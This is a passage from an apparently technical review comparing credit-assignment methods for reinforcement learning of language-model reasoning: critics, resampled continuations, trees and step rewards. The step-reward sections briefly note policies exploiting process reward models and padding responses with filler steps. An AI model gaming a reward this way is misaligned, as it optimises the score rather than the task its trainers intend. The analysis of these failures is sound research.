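With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. These figures are from March 2025, so they are useful for comparing the methods but not for judging what models can do now. VC-PPO's advantage did not extend to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where GRPO scored 49.4% and VC-PPO 48.8%.

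The rise from 5.6% to 41.9% comes from both repairs together. The published results include no run without the initial critic training. The run labelled as lacking separate lambdas has the same AIME and GPQA scores as the run with a policy $\lambda$ of 1, which suggests that it used 1 for both. The experiments therefore do not show how much the decay alone harmed the critic. Yuan and colleagues also argue that a critic trained with a different $\lambda$ adds no bias to the policy's update. Their derivation removes the prediction that GAE subtracts at the current token, but the later predictions remain in the sum, where their errors can bias the update.

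A month later, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed policy $\lambda$ in *VAPO* with one that depends on response length. A single setting cannot suit all lengths, because even $\lambda = 0.99$ passes 37% of the reward back over 100 tokens but only 0.004% over 1,000. They present VAPO as the first critic-based framework to outperform critic-free methods, although VC-PPO had already beaten GRPO on AIME.

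Others, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open training project from 2025, set $\lambda$ to 1. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found 1 best in a search between 0.95 and 1. This conflicts with the 29.4% in the table. Response length could be part of the reason, because Kazemnejad and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens, and longer responses add more noise at $\lambda = 1$. But Wang and colleagues trained successfully at $\lambda = 1$ with up to 8,192 tokens. Critic quality could also matter, since a smaller $\lambda$ helps only when the critic's predictions are good.

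### How accurate are critics?

Kazemnejad and colleagues checked PPO's critic against values estimated from 256 fresh continuations per prefix. The critic scored well on the standard measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in true values that its predictions capture. This was between 0.7 and 0.9. Other measurements, on a 7-billion-parameter model and competition problems, were much worse. The share of predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to only 65%, and the critic often rated hopeless prefixes as promising and vice versa. For most of training, it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

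These results are compatible if the critic mainly learns which problems are hard. Explained variance pools prefixes from all problems and measures the spread of their values around one overall mean. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and prefix values vary around their problem's success rate with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance is then 0.16 between problems and 0.04 within them. A critic that predicted only each problem's success rate would explain 80% of the total variance, but it would give all five next steps the same value and could only guess among them. A group mean estimates the same success rate without a second network.

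The critic's error also grew as responses went on, as expected if it tracked only the problem's difficulty, because the true value of a prefix starts at the prompt's value and ends at 0 or 1. Kazemnejad and colleagues instead suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization there, while later steps are more varied. Both causes may contribute. Computing explained variance separately within each problem would help distinguish them.

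Wang and colleagues tested whether the critic could predict if value rises or falls within a response. For 64 training problems with eight responses each, they estimated the value at nine points along every response, using 128 continuations per point. They then compared the direction of the critic's predicted change between neighbouring points with that of the estimated change, excluding intervals where the estimate did not change. Early in training, a standard PPO critic for an 8-billion-parameter model got the direction right 50.3% of the time. By the last checkpoint, this had fallen to 45.9%, which is worse than chance. Because some of the estimated changes are sampling noise, even a perfect critic would not score 100% on this test, but it should score well above 50%.

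Comparing PPO with SPPO, another method from 2026, indirectly tests whether PPO's token-by-token predictions carry useful information. SPPO uses a learned critic only to predict the success rate on the prompt, and every token in the response gets the reward minus that prediction. If PPO's token-by-token predictions helped, PPO should beat SPPO, but it did not in experiments by Wang and colleagues. With eight responses per prompt, SPPO averaged 35.6% on mathematics with Qwen3-4B-Base and 38.0% with Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 34.6% and 37.5% for PPO.

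Predicting the prompt's value is still useful when there is no group of responses to average over. With only one response per prompt, GRPO has no baseline, but PPO reached 37.4% with the 8-billion-parameter model, almost the same as with eight responses per prompt. SPPO reached 37.3%, so here too it was enough to predict the prompt's value.

### A critic that adds up changes

Wang and colleagues propose a critic that outputs changes in value instead of a separate value for each prefix. Their method, Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO), starts from Bayes' rule. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the log-odds, or logit, are their logarithm. When the model writes a token, the log-odds change by

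$$\operatorname{logit} V(s_{t+1}) - \operatorname{logit} V(s_t) = \log \frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}.$$

A token raises the value if it is more common in responses that go on to succeed than in those that fail. In the integral example, the value before the substitution is 0.4, so the odds of success are 2 to 3. The right substitution appears in all successes and in one in six failures. Choosing it therefore multiplies the odds by 6, which raises them to 4 to 1 and the value to 0.8.

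The TPPO critic outputs one number per position, $f(s_i)$, adds these numbers up and converts the running total into a probability:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \le t} f(s_i)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds back into probabilities. It trains on the same outcomes as an ordinary critic and needs no extra responses. Since each output affects every later prediction, it receives a training signal from the whole rest of the response. The formula adds no information about the steps, however. An ordinary critic could represent the same values, and nothing forces the learned outputs to match the true changes. Any benefit has to come from making the right values easier to learn.

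Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, TPPO scored 41.6% on Qwen3-4B-Base and 45.9% on Qwen3-8B-Base, which were 7.0 and 8.4 points above PPO. With one response per prompt, it gained 7.5 points on the larger model. Both the running total and the loss function mattered. An ordinary critic with TPPO's cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for predicting probabilities, improved on PPO but stayed below TPPO. TPPO with a squared-error loss deteriorated early in training.

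The evidence that better credit for individual steps explains these gains is weaker. In a controlled test, Wang and colleagues trained different critics on the same fixed policy. With the same cross-entropy loss, the ordinary critic got the direction of change right 50.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 49.3% to 52.1%) and the TPPO critic 52.7% (51.7% to 53.8%), so the intervals overlap. When policy and critic trained together, TPPO's critic led by 3.9 to 6.8 percentage points at the last four checkpoints, partly because PPO's critic got worse.

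They also report that the signs of TPPO's advantages agreed with a reference computed from sampled continuations 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did at those checkpoints. This is weak evidence about the critic. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is $R - \hat V(s_t)$, and for any prediction between 0 and 1 its sign depends only on whether the response was correct. That sign can disagree with the reference only where the reference is exactly zero, which happens when all 128 continuations ended the same way as the response. Such cases seem to have been much more common in the PPO model's responses. At the last checkpoint, the estimated value changed in 48.6% of PPO's intervals and 67.6% of TPPO's. This 19.0-point difference is close to the reported 19.4-point gain in sign agreement, and the two figures are within two points of each other at every earlier checkpoint. Most of the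 gain therefore probably reflects a difference between the two policies' responses.

Other explanations fit the results at least as well. TPPO's predictions were closer to the sampled values at every position on AIME problems, which reduces noise even if the critic rarely identifies the decisive step. Its training also had smaller gradients, and its policy lost randomness more slowly, so it kept exploring longer. The tests only used models with at most 9 billion parameters.

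### Treating value prediction as classification

*Start Classifying* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept a separate prediction for each prefix but changed how the critic learns it. The critic, HL-Gauss, divides the range from −0.1 to 1.1 into 101 bins and assigns a probability to each. Its training target is a narrow bell curve around the observed return, and PPO uses the mean of the predicted distribution as the value.

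On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy over five competition benchmarks rose from 15.9% with ordinary PPO to 18.7%. DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, scored 16.0%. The benefit seems to depend on the details of the target. Widening the target's bell curve to 2.7 times its width cut the gain over PPO from 2.9 points to 0.6. A critic that classified each prefix as a future success or failure scored 15.5%, no better than ordinary PPO, although Wang and colleagues found an improvement from a similar change of loss.

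Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to better calibration, meaning that predicted probabilities match actual success rates more closely. Measured against values from 256 continuations, the ordinary critic was too optimistic about prefixes that were likely to fail. On prefixes with a true success rate below 50%, its Brier score (a squared-error measure for probabilities) was 0.296, compared with 0.121 for HL-Gauss.

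At $\lambda = 1$, this optimism does not bias the average update, but it can add a lot of noise. If a prefix has a true value of 0.1 and the critic rates it at 0.6, a rare success gets a weight of +0.4 instead of +0.9, and each of the many failures gets −0.6 instead of −0.1. The mean squared weight nearly quadruples, from 0.09 to 0.34.

Zhou and colleagues also favour their critic because it gave successes and failures average advantages of similar size, +0.458 and −0.466, compared with +0.227 and −0.597 for the ordinary critic. But symmetry is not a goal in itself, because with exact values the two averages have equal size only if successes and failures contribute the same number of prefixes. On a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, a success should receive an advantage nine times the size of a failure's.

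### What a critic costs, and how it compares with GRPO

A critic is often as large as the policy. Kazemnejad and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimizer need 112 gigabytes of memory, which doubles the requirement. The critic also has to process every response twice, once to make its predictions and once to learn from the outcome. The repairs add more settings to tune and a warm-up phase, which took 30 steps for Zhou and colleagues and 100 in the best setting of Yuan and colleagues. GRPO avoids all of this, and *VAPO* lists the saved computation and the instability of critics on complex tasks as reasons for leaving them out.

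Whether the expense pays off depends on the critic, as the average scores from the three sets of experiments show.

| Experiment | GRPO or DAPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with a modified critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 35.8% | 5.6% | 41.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.0% | 15.9% | 18.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.4% | 34.6% | 41.6% |
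| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.5% | 37.5% | 45.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 19.0% | 16.3% | 19.9% |

Ordinary PPO never beat the critic-free method in these comparisons, so a team that compared the two had good reason to drop the critic. The modified critics won every time in experiments run by their own designers, but those results may not hold when others run the methods. When Wang and colleagues ran VAPO as a baseline, it scored below GRPO on both Qwen3 models, with 32.0% on the smaller and 37.6% on the larger.

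None of the three comparisons in the table holds total compute equal. The methods start from the same model and train on the same problems, but PPO uses additional compute for its critic, which a GRPO run could use for more responses or more updates. Equalizing compute might eliminate the 0.9-point lead on Llama-3.2-3B, though a ten-point lead might well remain.

### Does a critic punish useful mistakes?

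The 2025 report on Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a different reason for leaving out the critic. A critic would penalise a wrong step, even though the model could learn from such errors how to notice and correct mistakes. With a reward based only on the final answer, a model that made an error and recovered would still earn the full reward.

A true value function already accounts for recoveries, because the value is the success rate over everything the model might write next, including corrections. Suppose the value is 0.5 before an error. The model corrects the error 60% of the time, which brings the value back to 0.5, and otherwise it fails. The value just after the error is then $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. The error has an advantage of −0.2, correcting it has +0.2, and failing to correct it has −0.3. The penalty for the error equals the drop in the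 chance of success, and the correction receives separate credit. The penalty shrinks as the model gets better at correcting errors.

Dropping the critic does not stop training from removing the error either, since GRPO's uniform weights discourage it as much on average as true advantages would. But GRPO's updates are noisier, so they may, by accident, take longer to remove it, which leaves the model more time to learn the recovery.

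The objection is stronger against an inaccurate critic used with a small $\lambda$. Such a critic may undervalue an unusual step, such as abandoning a failed approach, and the outcome does little to correct the error. The objection applies most directly to a grader that deducts points for every wrong line, even if the model later fixes it.

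## What do Monte Carlo value estimates from the middle of a response add?

A critic estimates how likely an unfinished solution is to end in a correct answer. Another way to estimate this is to have the model finish the solution several times and count the correct answers. VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, replaces PPO's critic with these counts and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged. For each training response, VinePPO does the following:

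1. It splits the response into steps. In grade-school word problems every line is a step. In competition problems a step ends at a line break or punctuation mark outside a formula, and the program tries to divide steps of more than 100 characters further, for instance at an equals sign.
2. It feeds the prompt and the steps so far back to the current model and samples $K$ fresh continuations $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$.
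3. It checks their final answers and takes the average reward as the value of the prefix:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k).$$

4. It gives every token in a step the same advantage, which is the estimated value after the step minus the estimated value before it.

A finished response needs no continuations, because its value is its reward. The model does not train on the continuations, which serve only to estimate values.

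Zhang's survey instead defines the advantage as the final reward minus the estimated value of the prefix. Both formulas produce the same update on average but treat individual responses differently. Suppose the model solving the integral picks the right substitution and then makes a mistake in the computation. Under the original formula, a response's own outcome affects only the advantage of its last step, so the substitution gets about $0.8 - 0.4 = +0.4$. Under the survey's formula, it gets about $0 - 0.4 = -0.4$, so it is penalized for the later mistake.

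Such restarts are easy with text but rare elsewhere. To return a robot to the middle of a task, an experimenter would have to restore every position and speed. Gym, a standard library of test environments, resets only to the starting state. Schulman and colleagues used such restarts in 2015 in the "vine" variant of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, and noted that the method works only where intermediate resets are possible. Go and chess programs have long relied on the ability to return to intermediate positions.

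### How many continuations are enough?

The estimate is unbiased for any $K$, even 1, but it is noisy. A single continuation from a prefix of value $V$ has variance $V(1-V)$, and an advantage contains two such estimates. For the right substitution, the value is 0.4 before the step and 0.8 after it, so the variance of the estimated advantage is

$$\frac{0.24 + 0.16}{K} = \frac{0.40}{K}.$$

Resampling gives this step's weight a variance of 0.40 with one continuation and 0.044 with nine. Using the final reward minus the known value of the prompt gives a variance of 0.16, with no extra sampling. Resampling is therefore less noisy on this step only if $K$, the number of continuations, is at least 3.

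The break-even point differs between steps. The table gives the mean squared weight on each step, averaged over everything the model might do.

| Weight | Routine rewriting | Substitution | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus the prompt's value | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Resampling, $K = 1$ | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Resampling, $K = 3$ | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Resampling, $K = 9$ | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
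| Exact values | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Resampling helps with the computation even at one continuation ($K = 1$), because the outcome of the finished response is already known and only the value before the step needs estimating. For the substitution as a whole, resampling helps only with more than four continuations. After a wrong substitution, the final reward is always 0 and so has no noise, but the estimate of the value before the step is still noisy.

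Kazemnejad and colleagues tested $K$ = 1, 3 and 9 on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose with each increase, and larger values also led to faster progress per hour, although each update took longer. This fits the calculation, but small values of $K$ also worked well, which the first two columns of the table would not predict.

The likely reason is that most prefixes in real responses have values near 0 or 1, where even one continuation nearly always gives an accurate estimate. VinePPO's accuracy measurements support this, since between 70% and 90% of its estimates were within 0.05 of the value from 256 continuations. An estimate from nine continuations must be a multiple of 1/9, so it can never be that close when the true value is 0.5 (4/9 and 5/9 both miss by 0.056). Such a high share of close estimates is possible only if middling values are uncommon.

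Single value estimates can mislead when values are near the middle of their range. In one example from Kazemnejad and colleagues, the model adds 2 to a fraction, and VinePPO gives one line of the derivation an advantage of −0.3 and the next +0.4, although they call neither line meaningfully wrong or insightful. One value estimate that was too low by chance would produce this pattern, because the estimate at the boundary between two steps is added in the first step's advantage and subtracted in the second's.

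### Training results

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They first fine-tuned each model on worked solutions from the same dataset. Every method used 64 responses per question, eight in each of eight passes through the data.

VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO in all four combinations of model and dataset, and its lead was larger on MATH. For scale, PPO reached 42.8% on MATH with the larger model, and GRPO reached 44.6% on GSM8K with the smaller one. VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, so it generalized better. When the sampling temperature was raised to 1.0, PPO's training on the larger model diverged, while VinePPO's sped up.

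The comparison with PPO is clean because VinePPO used the settings the team had tuned for PPO and changed only the advantages. The comparison with GRPO and RLOO is less clean because, to keep their training stable, the team penalized drift from the starting model 30 times as strongly as it did for PPO. That penalty may explain part of their deficit, though they may have needed it because their updates are noisier.

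On MATH, VinePPO needed more time for each update but far fewer updates to match PPO's best accuracy.

| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per update, PPO | 80 s | 312 s |
| Average time per update, VinePPO | 380 s | 583 s |
| Reduction in updates to reach PPO's peak | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in total time to reach PPO's peak | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

These numbers agree for the larger model. For the smaller one, the average update times imply that total time fell by a factor of about 1.9, not 3.0. VinePPO's early updates could explain the gap if they were faster than its average.

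All of these results come from 2024 models that had been fine-tuned on worked solutions before reinforcement learning and that wrote responses of at most 1,024 tokens. The experiments don't show whether the method helps a model that writes 20,000 tokens and abandons approaches halfway and returns to them, or a model that begins reinforcement learning without that fine-tuning.

### What long responses would cost

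For a response with 100 steps and $K = 9$, VinePPO samples 900 continuations. These are on average about half as long as the full response, so VinePPO generates about 450 responses' worth of text to assign credit within one response. If the response has 10,000 tokens, that is 4.5 million tokens. The eight H100 processors in the larger experiment generated up to 30,000 tokens per second. At that rate, one response would take two and a half minutes and a batch of 512 would take 21 hours.

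Short responses made the method practical. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of about eight steps for a MATH solution. At that length, a batch of 512 responses needs some 37,000 continuations, or about as much text as 20,000 full responses. Yet VinePPO's updates on the larger model took only 271 seconds longer than PPO's, which also included training a critic. In that set-up, generating text took little time compared with learning from it.

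When generation takes most of the compute, the text generated for resampling may be more useful as training data. In the integral example, with three steps of equal length, nine continuations from each prefix contain as much text as 18 full responses. If the program instead trained on 19 independent responses (the original and 18 more) with uniform credit, the averaged noise on the routine step would have a variance of $0.24/19 = 0.013$, compared with 0.053 for one response with resampled values. The ratio between these variances grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Resampling can still be the better choice if an update on one more response takes much more compute than generating it. Kazemnejad and colleagues gave every method the same number of training responses, not the same amount of generated text, so their results do not show which use of the text is better.

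### Fewer measuring points

One way to reduce the computation is to estimate values at fewer places. Guo and colleagues divide responses by counting cutpoints, which are tokens sampled with a probability below 0.9, instead of using line breaks. Between cutpoints, every token had a probability of at least 0.9, so the value can hardly change. Their method for short responses, SPO-chain, ends a segment after every five cutpoints and estimates the value at each boundary from nine continuations. It applies the segment's advantage only to the cutpoints and masks out all other tokens.

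On GSM8K with RhoMath 1.1B, SPO-chain reached 56.7%, beating VinePPO while spending less time on sampling. GRPO reached 45.7% in the paper's own run and also stayed well behind SPO-chain at equal running time. Segments of two cutpoints did slightly better than segments of five, and segments of 100 did much worse. Assigning some credit within the response evidently helped, but dividing it more finely soon added little.

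However, much of the lead over GRPO comes from the mask. Adding it to GRPO, without any value estimates, raised accuracy from 45.7% to 53.6%. SPO-chain without the mask scored 55.0%. Segment credit therefore added 9.3 points without the mask but only 3.1 with it. Guo and colleagues suggest that masking directs the update to the tokens that matter and may reduce overfitting.

### Trees that reuse the continuations

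VinePPO uses its continuations only to estimate values, while tree methods also train on them. In a tree method, the model writes an opening and then samples several continuations from it, each of which may branch again. The value of a prefix is estimated from the responses that share it. This is also true of the trees that Sullivan found in ordinary GRPO groups, but tree methods create the overlap deliberately and place it deeper in the response.

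SPO-tree, Guo and colleagues' version for long responses, branches six ways at each of three levels, which yields 216 responses per question. A segment's advantage is its value minus the mean value of the segments that continue the same prefix. SPO-tree spreads the responses over eight rounds of training to avoid overfitting to a few questions.

They compared SPO-tree with GRPO on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model Sullivan also used. They trained first with a context of about 2,000 tokens and then with 4,000. In the first stage, SPO-tree stayed ahead of GRPO throughout when the two were compared at equal running time. The final models scored as follows on a set of 500 MATH problems.

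| Context at test time | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

When the token limit is generous, SPO-tree's lead over GRPO shrinks to 0.8 points, or four problems. SPO-tree seems mainly to have taught the model to reach the answer in fewer tokens, and Guo and colleagues interpret the result the same way. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of credit assignment, because only SPO-tree used the probability mask.

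The tree also leaves most of a long response undivided. Its first two levels cover 600 tokens each, and the third covers the rest. The last 2,800 tokens of a 4,000-token response therefore share a single advantage, as would the last 96% of a 30,000-token response.

Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, place the branches at tokens to which the model gave low probability. For each prompt, the model writes six responses, then two new endings from each of two branching points in every response. This produces 30 responses for about as many generated tokens as 16 independent ones. The weight on a step is the sum of two differences: its value minus the average over all responses, and its value minus that of the preceding step. The method divides this sum by the square root of the number of responses that share the step, so that shared text does not dominate the update.

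Average accuracy over six benchmarks in mathematics and code was higher with trees for all three models.

| Model | Independent responses | TreeRL |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 27.2% | 29.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 41.6% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.5% | 65.8% |

Hou and colleagues matched the amount of generated text but not the training compute, since each update used 480 responses with trees and 256 without. Better credit assignment may explain only part of the gain. Each tree has five endings, so each value inside it is estimated from at most five outcomes, and often from only one. By the calculation above, estimates that rough can add as much noise as they remove. The rest of the gain could come from the extra responses and their greater variety.

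Comparisons involving newer tree methods have similar problems. *TreeAdv* (2026) gives its trees 16 responses per prompt, but its experiment with DAPO, the refined version of GRPO, doubles DAPO's sampling budget to make room for them. *CATPO* (2026) points out that a tree, like a GRPO group, contributes nothing to the update when all its responses earn the same reward.

### Where to put the branches

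A model can be very unsure which of two phrases to write even when both lead to the same answer, and branching there wastes text. In *EPIG-Tree*, Khomich, Hermansson and Hakimi (2026) instead ask which extra sample would most reduce the error in the policy gradient. They split the variance at a branching point into the part due to the choice made there and the part due to everything after it. At the substitution in the integral example, these parts are 0.16 and 0.08. Sampling more choices at that point reduces the first part, and sampling more continuations of the same choice reduces the second.

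For the second part they derive a rule. The best number of continuations after a choice is proportional to

$$\frac{w\, \lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \rVert\, \sigma}{\sqrt{c}},$$

where $w$ is the weight of the choice in training, the middle factor measures how strongly an update on it moves the parameters, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome afterwards and $c$ is the cost of one continuation. After the wrong substitution the outcome is certain, so $\sigma = 0$ and further continuations are useless. After the right one $\sigma = 0.4$. The program does not know these numbers beforehand and has to estimate them from a few pilot samples.

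EPIG-Tree's branching rule worked well in simulated control tasks but made little measurable difference on single written responses. On a small set of MATH problems, EPIG-Tree reached 38.2% and GRPO 20.6%. On a hard subset of GSM8K, TreeRL's branching rule did best, with 82.8%. Khomich and colleagues ran only one random seed and conclude that trees helped but that the choice of branching rule did not clearly matter. A bug in one version of their code, which left answer tokens out of the update, had a larger effect. Fixing it raised EPIG-Tree's score on the GSM8K subset from 54.7% to 78.1%.

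They also froze an 8-billion-parameter model and measured the cosine similarity between each method's update and a reference computed from 64 responses. A cosine of 1 means that two updates point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. GRPO scored 0.23, a simplified EPIG-Tree 0.07 and TreeRL's branching rule 0.02. The reference was a GRPO-style update, which favours GRPO, so the ranking is weak evidence against trees. But even 0.23 is low, which illustrates how noisy a single update is when each response provides only one bit.

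### Feeding text back in is not replaying the computation

All these methods assume that a model given a prefix is in the same state as when it wrote that prefix, but the numbers inside the network differ slightly. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions affects the last digits. That order depends on which other requests the processor is handling at the same time, and on whether the model reads the prefix in one pass or wrote it token by token. A tiny difference can change which token the model chooses next, and the rest of the continuation then changes too.

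Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect at tokens where the model's two best candidates had similar probabilities. Each token's estimated credit was the success rate after the chosen candidate minus the rate after the runner-up. Matteson ran the same continuations three times with identical random seeds. The first two runs resumed from the stored internal state of the original generation, and the third fed the text back into the model. Because the first two runs used the same procedure, the disagreement between them gives a noise floor.

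In the main test, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four continuations per candidate, the two identical runs disagreed on whether the credit was positive, zero or negative in 15.1% of cases, excluding tokens whose credit was zero in every run. With the text fed back in, disagreement with the first run rose to 33.8%. Most of these changes were to or from zero. Credit switched between positive and negative in 3.9% of cases, compared with 1.1% between identical runs.

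This is probably a minor problem for training. The average error was −0.011, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the errors should largely cancel over many tokens. Using identical seeds also makes the disagreement look more serious than it is for a method like VinePPO, which draws random continuations. For such a method, a rounding difference only replaces one random draw with another, and the variance formula above already includes the noise of random draws.

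The problem is greater for studies that single out decisive tokens. When Matteson selected all tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5, 84% of the tokens selected in either of the two identical runs were selected in both. Feeding the text back in lowered this overlap to 68%. Software that fixes the order of additions ran more slowly but gave identical results in all three runs on 395 tokens. Matteson recommends resuming from the stored state where such software is not available, and reporting the noise floor in every case. The tests cover only GSM8K and one inference program, and Matteson develops a tool for storing model states, which gives him an interest in recommending their use.

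The floor matters most when there are few continuations. With four per prefix, a change in value of 0.25 means that one continuation ended differently.

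## Do step rewards beat outcome rewards when the two are compared directly?

Critics and resampled continuations only divide the outcome reward among the steps, whereas a separate reward for each step can change the goal of training. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows when this happens.

### When does a step reward change the goal?

Their rule uses a potential, which is any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number. Suppose the extra reward for moving from one state to the next is

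$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The best policy then stays the same in every task. For any other form of extra reward, there are tasks in which the best policy changes.

When a language model writes a response, $\gamma = 1$ and the state is the prefix. The extra rewards over a response sum to $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ because the intermediate terms cancel, as they do for the advantages. If all finished responses have the same potential, usually zero, the extra rewards add the same total to every response to a prompt and don't change their ranking.

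Ng and colleagues mention a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for riding towards its goal but not penalized for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. A potential-based reward would have subtracted as much for riding away as it added for riding closer. A language model can exploit step rewards in a similar way. If a correct answer earns 1 and each correct line earns another 0.1, a correct three-line solution earns 1.3, while a failed attempt with 14 correct lines earns 1.4.

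The rule also limits how much a potential can help. Most policy-gradient methods weight a token by all the rewards after it. With a final potential of zero, the bonuses after token $t$ add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$, which depends only on the prefix. The potential then acts as a baseline, so it can reduce noise but doesn't change the average update. A step reward can change the average update only if it breaks the rule or counts only at its own step.

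### Where step rewards come from

A process reward model's scores are usually not differences in a potential, so adding them up can favour responses with many good-looking steps.

Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, instead score a step by how much it raises another model's chance of finishing correctly. This is a difference in a potential, namely the other model's value. But they count it only at its own step, so the average weight on a step becomes

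$$A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s_t, a_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\mu$ is the other model and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. If the two models are the same, this only scales up the usual update.

A different model's success rate can show progress that the current model can't exploit. Suppose the model in the integral example computes correctly only 1% of the time after the right substitution. Choosing that substitution raises its success rate from 0.005 to 0.01, an advantage of 0.005. For a second model that computes correctly 80% of the time, the advantage is 0.4. A model strong enough to recover from any substitution would give no guidance, because its chance of success would be the same whichever one was chosen.

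PRIME (Cui and colleagues, 2025) obtains step rewards from outcomes alone. It trains a language model to predict whether responses are correct, and scores each token by the log-ratio of that model's probability to a reference model's. The idea rests on an exact identity. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximises the outcome reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Then

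$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = V_\beta(s_{t+1}) - V_\beta(s_t), \qquad V_\beta(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta} \mid s\big].$$

Each log-ratio is the change in a potential that equals $R$ at the end of the response. PRIME uses these log-ratios as token rewards and sums them from each token to the end. If they were exact, the sum would be the outcome reward minus a baseline, much like the weights from a critic at $\lambda = 1$. A learned model only approximates them, and its errors can change the objective being optimized.

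Formal proof checkers can also judge individual steps, but a fixed reward for every valid step breaks the rule. A teacher model can score every token using the probabilities it assigns, but the best policy under those scores is to imitate the teacher, including its mistakes.

### Early comparisons favoured step rewards

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) also compared the two, using GRPO to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Scoring every step led to better results on grade-school and competition math problems than giving one score at the end. But both versions took their scores from learned reward models, so the comparison doesn't show whether step rewards beat an answer checker.

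Setlur and colleagues reported larger gains. On Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters, progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 6 percentage points over outcome rewards and needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples during reinforcement learning. That comparison leaves out the continuations sampled from the other model to train the progress scorer.

Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with RLOO using only outcome rewards, on a 7-billion-parameter model derived from Qwen2.5-Math. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, and its final reward was 6.9% higher. It also kept updating its scorer on the policy's latest responses, which they found important for preventing the policy from exploiting the scorer.

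*Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports that training on the sum of a fixed process reward model's later scores collapsed almost at once. Its method, PURE, uses the minimum of those scores instead. If a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, adding ten filler steps that each score 0.9 raises the sum by 9 but leaves the minimum at 0.1. On three base models, models trained with PURE performed as well as those trained on outcome rewards, after about 30% as many training steps. Adding outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems produced the best model.

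### DeepSeek-R1's three objections

DeepSeek-R1 learned long reasoning mainly from final-answer rewards. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on the model lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, the policy learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more compute and complicates the process. DeepSeek did find process reward models useful for choosing among finished responses.

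The objections are strongest for ordinary prose. In a formal language such as Lean, a proof consists of tactics, commands that each transform what remains to be proved. Each tactic is a natural step, and Lean checks it by fixed rules. This removes the first two objections, and the policy can't get Lean to accept an invalid tactic.

### Formal checkers: valid steps can still be useless

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) adds tactic-level rewards from Lean to GRPO. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. The method subtracts the group's mean outcome from each score and adds the result to the usual GRPO weight, but only for the first token of each tactic, which normally names the command.

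They describe these scores as a rough form of potential-based shaping, but don't claim that the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same. A true potential depends only on the prefix, whereas they compute theirs backwards from the end of each proof, so the same opening tactic scores 1 if the proof succeeds and −0.05 if it fails later.

Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers on 10,000 theorems, with four proofs per theorem and at most 1,024 tokens per proof. Training took 21 to 23 hours on four A6000 GPUs. Lean has to check every proof anyway, so the step scores take almost no extra computation. The table shows the results for one prover, STP-Lean, on two sets of theorems. A theorem counts as solved if at least one of 32 or 64 attempts succeeds.

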